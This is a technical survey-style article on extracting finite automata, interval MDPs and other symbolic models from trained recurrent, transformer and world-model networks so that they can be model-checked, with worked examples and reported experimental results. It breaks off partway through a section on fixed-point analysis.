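# Extracting finite-state and symbolic models from trained neural dynamics models

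## Neural dynamics models, finite models and model checking

A neural dynamics model is a trained neural network that takes a system's current state and an input or action, and predicts the next state or observation. When an agent uses such a network to predict its own environment, the network is called a world model. The state inside the network is a vector of real numbers, often hundreds of them, so an algorithm can't visit every possible state. Extraction methods build a much smaller model, with finitely many states or a short list of rules, that behaves enough like the network to stand in for it. An algorithm can then exhaustively test the small model for properties such as "the vehicle never hits a wall", a process called model checking. The small model is called an abstraction because each of its states stands for a whole set of the network's states.

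### What the network computes

A recurrent network keeps a vector $h$, its latent state, and updates it each time an input $x$ arrives:

$$h' = F(h, x)$$

In the textbook version, $F(h, x) = \tanh(Wh + Ux + b)$. Training sets the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$, and tanh keeps every coordinate between −1 and 1. Another function computes a prediction from $h'$. The state $h$ contains everything the network retains from earlier inputs, so after two histories that lead to the same $h$, the network responds identically to any later inputs. Finite-state machines also have this property, which is why it makes sense to attempt extraction.

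A latent world model has three parts. The encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state $z$. The latent transition takes $z$ and an action $a$ and produces the next latent state, either as a single vector or as a probability distribution over vectors. The decoder turns a latent state back into a predicted observation. To predict ten steps ahead, a program encodes once and applies the latent transition ten times. It needs the decoder only to show the predicted image. Many designs carry a recurrent vector alongside $z$ because a single image rarely shows how fast anything is moving.

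### Finite models

An automaton is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. A weighted automaton also attaches numbers, such as probabilities, to the transitions. If the network's inputs are continuous, extracting an automaton requires dividing the inputs into finitely many symbols, as well as dividing the network's states into finitely many groups.

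In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) start from a slightly richer object, the transition system. It consists of the states, the actions, the moves each action allows, the possible starting states, and a labelling function that assigns to each state the set of basic true-or-false statements, such as "collision", that hold there. They call these statements safety predicates, and every property that a model checker tests is built from them.

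A Markov decision process (MDP) adds chance. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, describes each step as a choice among the available actions, which the model leaves open, followed by a random draw of the next state from a distribution that depends on the current state and the action. Its running example is a machine with a task to do. A safe procedure finishes the task with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends the machine back to the start. A risky procedure finishes it with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails outright. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The machine never fails if its policy is to always use the safe procedure, and fails half the time if it takes the risk at its first opportunity. The probability of failure before the task is done therefore depends on the policy, and a model checker computes the smallest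 and largest values over all policies, here 0 and 0.5. An MDP with only one action in each state is a Markov chain.

The transition probabilities are rarely known exactly, so an interval MDP gives a lower and an upper bound for each. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the analysis as a game against an imagined opponent, "nature", who picks the actual probabilities from the permitted range to make the result as bad as possible. Definitions differ on whether a lower bound can be zero. *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2017) treats an interval MDP as a set of ordinary MDPs that share one graph, and so requires the lower bound of every possible transition to be above zero. Other work allows zero, which is convenient when it is unclear whether a transition exists.

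### A three-state example

A simple model of a vehicle has three states: *safe*, *warning* and *failure*. From safe, the vehicle stays safe with probability 0.9 and moves to warning with probability 0.1. From warning, it returns to safe with probability 0.7, stays in warning with probability 0.1 and moves to failure with probability 0.2. Failure is absorbing, which means the vehicle never leaves it.

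To compute the probability of failure within three steps, starting from the safe state, the checker works backwards. With no steps left, the probability is 1 in the failure state and 0 elsewhere. With one more step allowed, each state's probability is the average of its successors' previous probabilities, weighted by the transition probabilities.

| Steps allowed | From safe | From warning | From failure |
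|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.236 | 1 |

The entry for three steps starting from safe is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04. Adding up the paths gives the same number. The path safe, warning, failure has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Waiting one step in safe first gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018, and waiting one step in warning gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002. Adding up paths soon becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, whereas the table gains only one row per step.

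For an MDP with real choices, the same procedure takes the best or worst action at each state. Suilen and colleagues give the update for the largest probability of reaching a target as

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s, a, s')\, V_n(s')$$

with the value fixed at 1 on the target states. The method's name is value iteration.

The probability of failure within three steps is only 4%, but failure is certain in the long run, even though the vehicle can return to safe. The probability of failure within two steps is 0.02 from safe and 0.22 from warning, so each further pair of steps carries at least a 2% chance of failure from either state. The probability of surviving $k$ such pairs is therefore at most $0.98^k$, which tends to zero. Starting from safe, the vehicle takes 50 steps on average to fail, and the probability that it has failed after 100 steps is about 0.87.

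The same calculation works when a transition probability is uncertain. Suppose the probability $f$ of moving from warning to failure lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the probability of returning to safe adjusts to keep the total at 1. The three-step answer is then $0.2f$, so the checker reports a range from 0.02 to 0.06.

Most of the properties discussed below are reachability or safety properties. A reachability property concerns whether, or how probably, the system ever enters a given set of states. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so a finite run is enough to show a violation. "Never fail" is the negation of "eventually reach failure", so their probabilities add up to 1. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings et al., 2026) combines the two kinds of property into reach-avoid tasks. Its simulated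 car must reach a goal region and stay out of forbidden regions until it does. Temporal logic can express longer requirements, using operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". To check a temporal logic formula, an algorithm typically translates it into an automaton, runs the automaton alongside the model, and searches the combined states. If the property fails in a model without probabilities, the checker can return a counterexample, which is a concrete path that violates the property.

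### When one model may stand for another

A result about an abstraction applies to the original system only if the two are suitably related. Simulation is the weaker of the standard relations. An abstraction simulates a system if one can match each state of the system with a state of the abstraction so that matched states have the same labels, starting states match starting states, and every move of the system has a corresponding move in the abstraction that ends in matched states. Every path of the system then has a matching path in the abstraction, so if no path of the abstraction reaches failure, no path of the system does. Researchers call such an abstraction sound.

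The implication holds in only one direction, because the abstraction may contain paths that match no path in the original model. A violation along such a path is a spurious counterexample. Bisimulation rules out these paths by requiring the match in both directions. For probabilistic models, it requires matched states to have the same labels and, under each action, the same probability of moving into each group of matched states.

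In the vehicle model, suppose that only failure carries a label and someone merges safe and warning into one state, "running". This merger is not a bisimulation, because warning moves to failure with probability 0.2 and safe does so with probability 0. A sound abstraction can still use the merged state if it gives the move from running to failure the interval from 0 to 0.2. The worst-case probability of failure within three steps is then $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$, which is a correct upper bound but twelve times the true probability. The abstraction also allows a direct move from running to failure, which a vehicle starting in safe cannot make. If safe also moved to failure with probability 0.2, the merger would lose nothing.

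Trained networks almost never contain exact duplicates of this sort, so in practice researchers settle for one-sided guarantees or use a bisimulation metric to measure how far two states are from matching. For control, Riccardi and colleagues state that bounds on the probability of meeting a specification carry over from the abstraction to the original system when an appropriate relation holds between them.

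### Why not just test the network?

Testing takes less effort than model checking and is often better for finding faults, but passing every test does not prove that a system has none. Katoen's *Introduction to Model Checking* contrasts testing, which explores possible behaviours, with model checking, which checks the property in all states and needs a finite model to do so. In fifty separate three-step trials of the three-state vehicle, there is about a 13% chance of never seeing the failure, which has a 4% probability in each trial. If that probability were one in a million, thousands of trials could easily pass without a failure. Manganaris and colleagues make the same point about falsification, the deliberate search for violations, which can prove that a system violates a property but cannot guarantee that the system satisfies it.

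One can also analyse the network directly, using solvers that prove statements about a single evaluation, for instance that no sensor reading within a given range of noise makes a navigation network choose "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe these one-step methods as the most mature in the field. But even the one-step problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. And a policy that passes at every single step can still fail through errors that accumulate over many steps. A finite model is less detailed than the network, but it lets one follow every path for any number of steps. Finite models are also useful for more than checking. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*,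 notes that the algorithms which construct provably correct control policies need explicit finite models, and a shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions at runtime, can use one too.

Some researchers doubt that the trade is worthwhile. Manganaris and colleagues call the assumption that a discrete abstraction can faithfully model the environment "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases", and report that robotics research has shifted towards methods that scale better. The scaling problem applies fully to abstractions of trained networks, but the objection about faithfulness applies less directly, because the abstraction can be checked against the network's known equations.

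### Three gaps

Even if a model checker proves that an extracted model fails with probability at most 0.05, the vehicle may still be unsafe for three separate reasons.

The abstraction may differ from the network. Marzari and colleagues discuss this problem for recurrent networks, where earlier work divided the space of latent states into finitely many regions. These regions usually include vectors that no real input history could produce, so the checker may report violations that can never occur. Missing a real violation is more dangerous. If a method groups a rare latent state with its harmless neighbours and drops the one transition that leads to failure, the checker will certify the model even though the network can still fail. This literature uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement between the abstraction and the network.

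The network may differ from the environment, and verification is "only as good as the model of the system", as the lecture slides *Quest for correctness* put it. Suppose that the real vehicle moves from warning to failure with probability 0.2, but the network learned 0.1 because its training data contained few crashes. A perfect abstraction then yields a three-step failure probability of 0.02, which is correct for the network but half the true risk. Delgrange describes a warehouse robot whose world model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, because the forklifts that drive there never appeared in its experience.

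The formal predicate may differ from what people mean by it. Manganaris and colleagues write that the requirement for a system to behave "as desired" is "fraught with ambiguity". Writing a formula removes the ambiguity but doesn't guarantee that the formula expresses what people wanted. Suppose "collision" is defined as the centre of the vehicle coming within half a metre of an obstacle. A scraped corner may not count under this definition, and a vehicle that stays parked in the middle of the road forever satisfies the safety property because it never collides.

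Narrowing one gap does not narrow the other two. For example, if a network's training data contained no forklifts, a tighter abstraction of the network does not fix that omission.

### Fitted and constructed abstractions

Some methods fit the finite model to samples. They run the network, record its latent states or outputs, group similar ones, and count how often one group follows another. Other methods query the network and revise a candidate automaton until it agrees with the answers. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) learns from a system's observed behaviour, though it is not specific to neural networks. It defines a deterministic labelled MDP as one in which the current state, the action and the next label allow at most one next state. A recorded sequence of actions and labels therefore picks out a single path through the model, which makes it practical to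 count transitions.

Fitting needs little access to the network's internals and can produce compact models, but it introduces statistical error. If 10 of 50 visits to the warning state end in failure, the estimate is 0.2, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.34. Reporting the interval instead of only 0.2 makes this uncertainty explicit and turns the fitted model into an interval MDP. Even then, the guarantee holds only with the stated confidence, and only if the sampling conditions match those under which the system will run. Samples also cannot show that the states were grouped well.

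Other methods construct the abstraction together with a proof that it is sound. A typical procedure divides the state space into cells, computes where each action could send any point in each cell, and records the result as permitted moves or probability intervals. Riccardi and colleagues do this for a car with two position coordinates and a steering angle, starting from known equations of motion with random disturbances. Each state of their interval MDP is a cell of the car's state space. For a neural network, the hard part is bounding the output over a whole cell instead of at a few sampled points. The resulting guarantees cover states that were never visited, but they are loose, like the 0.488 above, when wide cells produce wide intervals. Narrower cells tighten the intervals, but the number of cells grows quickly with each added dimension.

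## Learning an automaton from a network's answers and traces

Methods for fitting an automaton to a network use its outputs on chosen inputs, its recorded latent states, or both. Researchers have tried them mostly on networks that classify sequences, such as by accepting or rejecting a string of letters, and sometimes on language models, which give each string a probability. For a neural dynamics model, the letters would be actions and the output would be a predicted label such as "collision", so the extracted automaton would be a Moore machine, which has an output for every state. This requires that the same actions always produce the same prediction, which rules out stochastic world models unless one uses weighted automata. It also requires that every sequence start from the same latent state, so the automaton covers only what the model predicts after one particular first observation.

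### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) builds an automaton from the replies to two kinds of query. A membership query is a single word, and the reply is "accept" or "reject". An equivalence query is a complete automaton, and the reply is "correct" or a counterexample, a word that the automaton misclassifies. Equivalence queries make a large difference to the running time. Adriaensen and Maene (2024) note in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* that finding the smallest automaton for a fixed list of labelled examples is NP-hard, whereas L* takes time polynomial in the number of states.

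Suppose a network reads words over the letters a and b, and accepts exactly those with no two consecutive a's. L* keeps a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. An entry is 1 if the network accepts the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 otherwise. At first the only prefix and the only suffix are the empty word ε. The network accepts ε, a and b, so nothing yet distinguishes one prefix from another, and L* guesses an automaton with a single state that accepts every word. The equivalence query returns the counterexample aa.

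The program now adds a and aa as prefixes. The rows for ε and a both contain a single 1, so they represent the same state in the table. But appending a to ε gives a, which the network accepts, while appending a to a gives aa, which it rejects. One state can't lead to two different states on the same letter, so the table is inconsistent. The program repairs it by adding the suffix a as a new column.

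| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix a | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 1 | start |
| a | 1 | 0 | after one a |
| aa | 0 | 0 | dead |
| b | 1 | 1 | start |
| ab | 1 | 1 | start |
| aaa | 0 | 0 | dead |
| aab | 0 | 0 | dead |

Three distinct rows remain, one for each state. The last four rows give the missing transitions. For example, reading b in the state "after one a" leads to the row for ab, which equals the row for ε, so the automaton returns to the start. The dead state is absorbing, like failure in the three-state vehicle model. The table is now consistent and closed, meaning that every one-letter extension of a main prefix has the same row as some main prefix. A second equivalence query confirms the automaton, after membership queries on only eleven different words.

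### Is the automaton equivalent to the network?

Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network. Equivalence queries are difficult because the network provides no way to compare it with an automaton. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) approximates the answer with a second automaton built from the network's latent states.

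They divide the space of latent states into cells, and each cell becomes one state of the second automaton. The first latent state to reach a cell determines the cell's output and transitions. The program then traverses both automata in parallel, shortest words first, and checks for two kinds of disagreement.

In the simpler kind of conflict, the network and the L* automaton give different outputs for a word, and L* uses that word as a counterexample to revise its automaton. In the other kind, two words lead to the same cell but to different states of the L* automaton. L* always produces a minimal automaton, so some suffix must give different outputs from those two states. The program appends this suffix to both words and runs the network on the results. If the network's output differs from the automaton's for either extended word, that word is a counterexample. If the outputs match for both,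 the cell contains latent states that behave differently, and the program splits it.

In the example above, suppose L* has reached three states but all latent states share one cell. The latent states after the words ε and a are then both in that cell, but the suffix a separates the corresponding automaton states. The network accepts a and rejects aa, as the automaton predicts. The partition is therefore too coarse, and the program separates the latent state after ε from the latent state after a.

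Weiss and colleagues make the split by training a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Each split adds one cell, however many dimensions the latent state has. If the partition starts as a single cell and the first guess also has a single state, the walk checks only ε, a and b, finds no disagreement, and accepts a wrong automaton. To avoid this, they supply one accepted and one rejected word at the start. They also use a cruder method for the first split, cutting along the ten dimensions where the conflicting latent states differ most, which can create up to 1,024 cells.

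Every counterexample from this procedure is genuine, and every state of the final automaton reflects a real difference in the network's behaviour. But Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either one matches the network. The final automaton is therefore not a sound abstraction, and a safety property that holds for it may fail for the network.

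### How well the method recovers automata

Weiss and colleagues first tested the method on the seven Tomita grammars, small languages over two letters whose automata have at most five states. For each grammar, they trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, a common recurrent design in which learned gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step. They recovered the correct automaton every time, in under two seconds.

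They then generated random automata with ten states over three letters and trained networks to imitate them. For GRUs with 500 hidden units per layer, the extracted automata had ten states and agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of random words of length 1,000. Extraction from one network with 50 hidden units produced an automaton with 155 states before the 30-second limit, while the other two networks of that size gave automata with 11 states. Across 54 experiments, some of which used another gated design, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the procedure finished with exactly the intended language in 36. In one case it stopped far too early, with a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

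Balanced parentheses are a harder test because no finite automaton can recognize them at unlimited nesting depth. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,600 strings each, with nesting up to depth 11, and limited each extraction to 400 seconds. They compared their partition with random testing, which looked for counterexamples by sampling up to 1,000 words of each length.

| Network | Source of counterexamples | Nesting depth reached | Agreement with network on training strings |
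|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | partition | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random words | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | partition | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random words | 3 | 94.19% |

The partition method also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepts, even though the GRU had a perfect score on its training set. Weiss and colleagues called such discoveries "annoyingly frequent". An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training and 2,000 test strings, but extraction soon showed that it accepts "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random testing found no counterexample for this network in 400 seconds, apart from the one supplied at the start.

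The email network also exposed the method's main limitation, which is that L* has no tolerance for noise. After 178 seconds, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training set was close to random. Because L* tries to reproduce every irregularity in the network, a network that has learned a messy approximation of a simple rule can lead to an enormous automaton. This hardly matters for finding errors, since the counterexamples are still useful, but it is a serious problem for model checking, because an extraction that runs out of time leaves no trustworthy model to check.

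### Random tests and conformance tests

Random testing finds fewer counterexamples, but it can come with a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, draw fresh sequences from a chosen distribution and accept a candidate automaton if it disagrees with the network on few enough of them. To limit the chance of a wrong acceptance to $\varepsilon$, with a margin $\gamma$ on the rate of agreement, they need

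$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2\gamma^2} \right\rceil$$

samples. With both parameters at 0.05, this gives 600 samples. They allow 30 disagreements among them, which is 5%. An automaton that agrees with the network on less than 90% of the distribution then has at most a 5% chance of passing.

That 5% is the risk for a single test. Hong and colleagues' program may try ten candidates in a row, and adding up the risks gives an upper bound of 50% on the chance that some bad candidate passes. They give a correction, which here requires about 460 additional samples per round.

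For safety, the larger problem is that random tests can miss rare disagreements. If 600 tests find no disagreement, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that disagreements make up less than about 0.5% of the distribution. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a disagreement. The choice of distribution also matters. Only about 0.2% of 30-letter words over a and b avoid two consecutive a's, so an automaton that rejects everything agrees with a network that correctly accepts only those words on 99.8% of uniformly random words of that length. It could still pass a test with 600 samples.

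Conformance testing replaces the distribution with the assumption that the network behaves like a machine with at most $k$ more states than the candidate. The test words combine a prefix that reaches each state, every middle part up to a certain length, and a suffix that separates states. If the network agrees with the candidate on all of these words and the assumption holds, the two are exactly equivalent. The eleven words in the table above achieve this for $k = 0$, because any automaton with at most three states that agrees on those words accepts the same language. Raising $k$ by one multiplies the number of longest middle parts by the size of the alphabet. With the 38 characters of the email example, there are 54,872 middle parts of length three alone. Nobody knows in advance how many states a trained network effectively has, so a pass rules out only alternatives with at most $k$ more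 states than the candidate.

### Grouping recorded latent states

An older approach builds the automaton directly from the latent states, without guessing one first. Omlin and Giles (1996) cut every dimension of the latent space into $q$ equal intervals, treat each box as a state, and explore the boxes from the network's initial state. They demonstrated this on networks with 8 hidden values, which give 256 boxes when $q = 2$. With 50 hidden values, there are $2^{50}$ boxes, about a quadrillion. When Weiss and colleagues ran the method on their own networks with $q = 2$, it failed to finish within 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states, and almost no sequence of length 1,000 stayed inside the explored part. Accuracy on the sequences that did was often above 99%, but this may only be because almost every latent state got its own box.

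Clustering avoids the explosion by sorting recorded latent states into a fixed number of groups, $k$. The k-means algorithm chooses the groups so that each state is close to the centre of its group, and the program then records how the network moves between them. However, the user has to choose $k$ beforehand, and the procedure doesn't detect when a group is too coarse. On the parentheses networks, Weiss and colleagues tried values of $k$ up to 100 and got automata that only roughly resembled balanced parentheses up to depth 3. On the email network, k-means produced an automaton that rejects everything.

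K-means groups states by distance, but an automaton needs the states in a group to have the same future. Two latent states can be very close together even though the same next action leads to a crash from only one of them. L* separates two states only when some suffix produces different outputs from them, which is the right criterion but needs many queries. *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* (Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud) combines the two approaches. It starts from k-means clusters to reduce the number of later refinements, then uses disagreements with L* to divide the space further with hyperplanes, which take less computation than support vector machines. Finding such groups does not establish that the network itself relies on them, which is a causal question.

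### Weighted automata from numerical outputs

Modelling a network that predicts probabilities requires a weighted automaton, whose transitions carry numbers. Spectral learning uses linear algebra to compute one from a Hankel matrix, which generalises the L* table. The matrix entry for prefix $u$ and suffix $v$ is the network's numerical output on the combined word, $H(u, v) = f(uv)$. The full matrix is infinite, but by a classical theorem its rank is finite if and only if some weighted automaton computes $f$. The rank then equals the smallest number of states such an automaton can have.

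For the language with no two consecutive a's, with output 1 for accepted words and 0 for the rest, the rank is two. The deterministic automaton needed three states, but the dead state's row contains only zeros and adds nothing to the rank. Prefixes ε and a with suffixes ε and a give

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad H_a = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad H_b = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

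where $H_a$ and $H_b$ contain the outputs with the letter a or b inserted between prefix and suffix. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ gives one transition matrix for each letter:

$$A_a = H^{-1}H_a = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad A_b = H^{-1}H_b = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The automaton starts with the row vector (1, 1), multiplies it by the matrix of each letter it reads, and outputs the first coordinate at the end. After the letter a, the vector is (1, 0), and after aa it is (0, 0), so the output is 0. These vectors are the rows of the L* table.

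With a real network, the selected block of the matrix usually has neither an exact inverse nor a low rank. Singular value decomposition splits the block into components ordered by size, and keeping the largest $r$ components produces an approximate automaton with $r$ states. In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud propose running this computation in a loop like the one of Weiss and colleagues, so that each counterexample adds new prefixes and suffixes. The paper presents only the design and leaves implementation and experiments to future work.

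Okudono and colleagues (2020) use regression to look for counterexamples. They fit a function from the network's latent states to the weighted automaton's state vectors, and use it to judge where the network and automaton might diverge. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) point out in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that this equivalence test has no theoretical guarantee.

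A weighted automaton may not be a Markov chain, because its weights can be negative and the weights leaving a state need not add up to 1. A probabilistic model checker can therefore reject an automaton produced by spectral learning even when the automaton's predictions are accurate.

### Inputs that are real numbers

One way to handle continuous inputs, such as a steering angle or a sensor reading, is to label each transition with a range of numbers. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extract such automata, which they call lattice automata, from recorded runs.

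The user first divides the inputs into classes, for example negative and non-negative numbers. The program arranges the recorded runs into a tree, where runs share a branch as long as their inputs fall into the same classes. Each node stores a box containing all the latent states recorded there. The program then merges nodes if they have the same output and the centres of their boxes point in similar directions. Merging widens the ranges on the transitions, so the final automaton still accepts every sequence that the network accepted in the recordings. It may also accept sequences that the network rejects, and if there are too few recordings, it may reject sequences that the network accepts. If two runs follow the same classes but end in different outputs, the classes are too coarse and the user has to try finer ones.

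For the Tomita grammars and seven variants with real-valued inputs, the extracted automata had one to four states and agreed with the network on every test. Slimi and colleagues state that these figures replace the ones in their workshop paper, after correcting errors in the merging code and the network training. The variants are a favourable case because membership in the language depends only on which of a few ranges each number falls in, so a good division of the inputs exists and is easy to find.

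Many rules about physical systems compare a value with an earlier one, which no fixed set of ranges can express. A register automaton can express a rule such as "the temperature always rises" because it stores past values in a few registers and its transitions can compare the current input with them. This rule needs only one register.

Hong and colleagues search for small register automata by simulated annealing, which makes random changes, keeps improvements, and sometimes keeps a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck. On 18 artificial languages, most of which involve this sort of comparison or simple counting, the automata had two to six states and one or two registers. All reached at least 99.4% accuracy except the one for a language that requires even numbers of both letters, where the search stopped at 79% after more than 12 minutes. On a real task, recognising the digit 1 from the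 average brightness of each row of an image, a four-state automaton reached 95.37%, compared with about 98.5% for the neural networks.

They then combined the search with the PAC test and an exact robustness check, which looks for a small change to an input that flips the automaton's answer. Of 190 combinations of task, network and distance measure, 38 ended with an accepted automaton that agreed with its network on at least 95.2% of the test samples. Another 142 ended with a small change that also flipped the network's answer, and 10 reached no conclusion. The program discarded 1,837 other changes that flipped the automaton's answer but not the network's. Because the automaton often makes errors that the network does not, one has to replay each change on the network before attributing the error to the network.

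The search is the slow part. On sequences of distinct values, search time grew from 6 seconds with two registers to 1,029 seconds with six, and for a language that needs 21 or more states, the search reached its 30-minute time limit. Checking a finished automaton took at most 11 seconds per sequence.

### Transformers

A transformer processes the whole sequence together through attention, which lets each position draw on the others, so it has no latent state that it updates at every step. Adriaensen and Maene still apply the method of Weiss and colleagues, using the activations just before the final output layer as the state. Their transformers have one layer and use a two-symbol input alphabet, and some of the training tasks come close to dynamics modelling. In one, the symbols mean "move left" and "move right" in a row of squares with a wall at each end, and the network predicts which square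 the agent is on.

For rows of two and three squares, extraction recovered the correct Moore machine in all six runs, in about 0.2 seconds each. The networks had trained on sequences of length 32, and the tests went up to length 100. The network and the extracted machine agreed on every late position for two squares and on 95% of them for three squares.

The result was very different for parity, which requires the network to track whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. The transformers did this correctly only on short sequences and did no better than guessing near the end of long ones. Extraction still returned the correct two-state parity machine in two of three runs. On average, the extracted machines agreed with the networks on only 49.6% of the late positions, which is chance level. The parallel walk had apparently checked only words short enough for the network to get right.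 Anyone who verified the two-state machine would have learned nothing about how the network behaves on long inputs.

A network can also fail to learn important states that its training data never reaches. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on accepted sequences, the networks never learned the dead state, and the extracted machines lacked it too. For the language that allows only 1s, the extracted machine matched the network perfectly while the network got every late position in the test set wrong. A dynamics model trained only on successful drives could lack a crash state for the same reason.

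Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, train a recurrent network to imitate a BERT-type transformer, matching both its answers and its final internal vector, and then extract an automaton from the recurrent network. When the transformer had learned the language perfectly, the automaton agreed with it on every test string. For five languages that the transformer had learned poorly, agreement was mostly between 69% and 76%, and some automata had around 30 states, although the intended ones have fewer than ten. The exception was parity, where the automaton agreed with the transformer on 99.6% of strings, although the recurrent network it came from agreed on only 49.9%, a gap that is hard to explain.

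Zhang and colleagues interpret the large automata as a sign that the transformers memorise sequences. They may be right, but L* also produces large automata for recurrent networks that haven't generalised, so size alone is weak evidence about transformers in particular. Adriaensen and Maene object to using a recurrent network as an intermediate step, because the automaton's states then correspond to the recurrent network's states and not to the transformer's.

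### Questions that no algorithm can answer

Better search can't completely remove the difficulty with equivalence queries. Marzouk and de la Higuera study language models with a single recurrent layer, rational weights and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such network and every weighted automaton, whether the two give the same weight to all strings. This holds even for deterministic probabilistic automata, so no algorithm can compute the distance between the two models in general.

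The proof relies on the fact that these networks can run any computer program. One hidden unit can store a stack of bits as the base-4 digits of a single number, and two stacks are enough to build a Turing machine. A general equivalence test could therefore be used to answer questions about arbitrary programs that are known to be undecidable. Another of their results, closer to safety, concerns a set of bad strings described by an automaton. No algorithm can always decide whether the network gives any of these strings a weight at or above a chosen threshold.

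Restricting the comparison to a finite set of strings makes equivalence decidable, but the problem is still EXP-hard, so the worst case takes exponential time. If the weights a network assigns to strings are guaranteed to form a probability distribution, an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the network and a probabilistic automaton, for any computable activation function. It can list strings until the remaining probability is smaller than the permitted error, and ignore the rest. On a finite set of strings, this approximation is still NP-hard, including for LSTMs and networks with finite precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera also cite an earlier proof that it is undecidable whether a ReLU network's weights form a probability distribution.

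These theorems concern language models, but the construction is built into the recurrent update, so the problem is unlikely to be any easier for recurrent dynamics models with exact arithmetic. On real computers, finite precision makes every recurrent network with finitely many input symbols a finite automaton in principle. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that two deterministic automata can be compared in polynomial time. However, that time is polynomial in the number of states, and a latent state of one hundred 32-bit numbers can take up to $2^{3200}$ values.

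## Fixed points and linear approximations of trained recurrent networks

A network that stores information between inputs must keep its latent state nearly constant until the next input. Fixed points, where the state can remain unchanged, are therefore natural candidates for the states of a finite machine, and a program can search for them in the network's equations without any membership queries. Neuroscientists developed this analysis to understand how trained networks compute rather than to verify them, so it provides very few guarantees, although it explains a lot about the networks' mechanisms.

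### Searching for states that stay put

A fixed point for the input $x$ is a latent state $h^*$ with $F(h^*, x) = h^*$. Running the network finds only the fixed points that attract nearby states. To find the others, Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned the search into a minimisation problem. For a network that updates in discrete steps, their function becomes

$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h, x) - h \rVert^2$$

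which is half the squared length of the step that the network would take from $h$. It equals zero exactly at the fixed points, including those that repel. Because $q$ can have many separate minima, the program repeats the minimisation from many starting states, usually ones recorded while the network performs its task.

Some minima of $q$ are above zero. At these minima, called slow points, the state still moves, but so little that it may look stationary throughout the task. Whether a slow point counts as a fixed point depends on the user's threshold for $q$. A threshold of $10^{-8}$ allows steps of length 0.00014, which could move the state a distance of 1.4 over 10,000 updates. This drift hardly matters in a task of a hundred steps, but a finite-state machine with a self-loop at this point would represent the network as retaining its memory forever.

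Near a fixed point, a small deviation $\delta$ becomes approximately $J\delta$ after one step, where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial F_i / \partial h_j$ at $h^*$. Along an eigenvector of $J$, each step multiplies the deviation by the eigenvalue $\lambda$, so the deviation shrinks if $|\lambda| < 1$ and grows if $|\lambda| > 1$. A point where every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1 is an attractor, and the set of states that end up there is its basin. A saddle attracts along some directions and repels along others. A complex pair of eigenvalues makes the state rotate around the point by the eigenvalues' angle at each step, so an angle of 0.1 radians gives one turn in about 63 steps. If the pair's magnitude is slightly above 1, the state spirals outwards, and the network's nonlinearity can hold it in a steady oscillation.

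### One neuron with two memories

The network $h' = \tanh(2h)$ has a single unit and no input. Its fixed points are 0 and about ±0.96. The Jacobian is the slope, which at a fixed point equals $2(1 - h^2)$. This is 2 at zero and about 0.17 at the outer points, so zero repels and the outer points attract. Starting from 0.1, the state goes through 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94 toward 0.96. Minimising $q$ from the same start leads to zero instead, so the search can find unstable fixed points that simulation moves away from.

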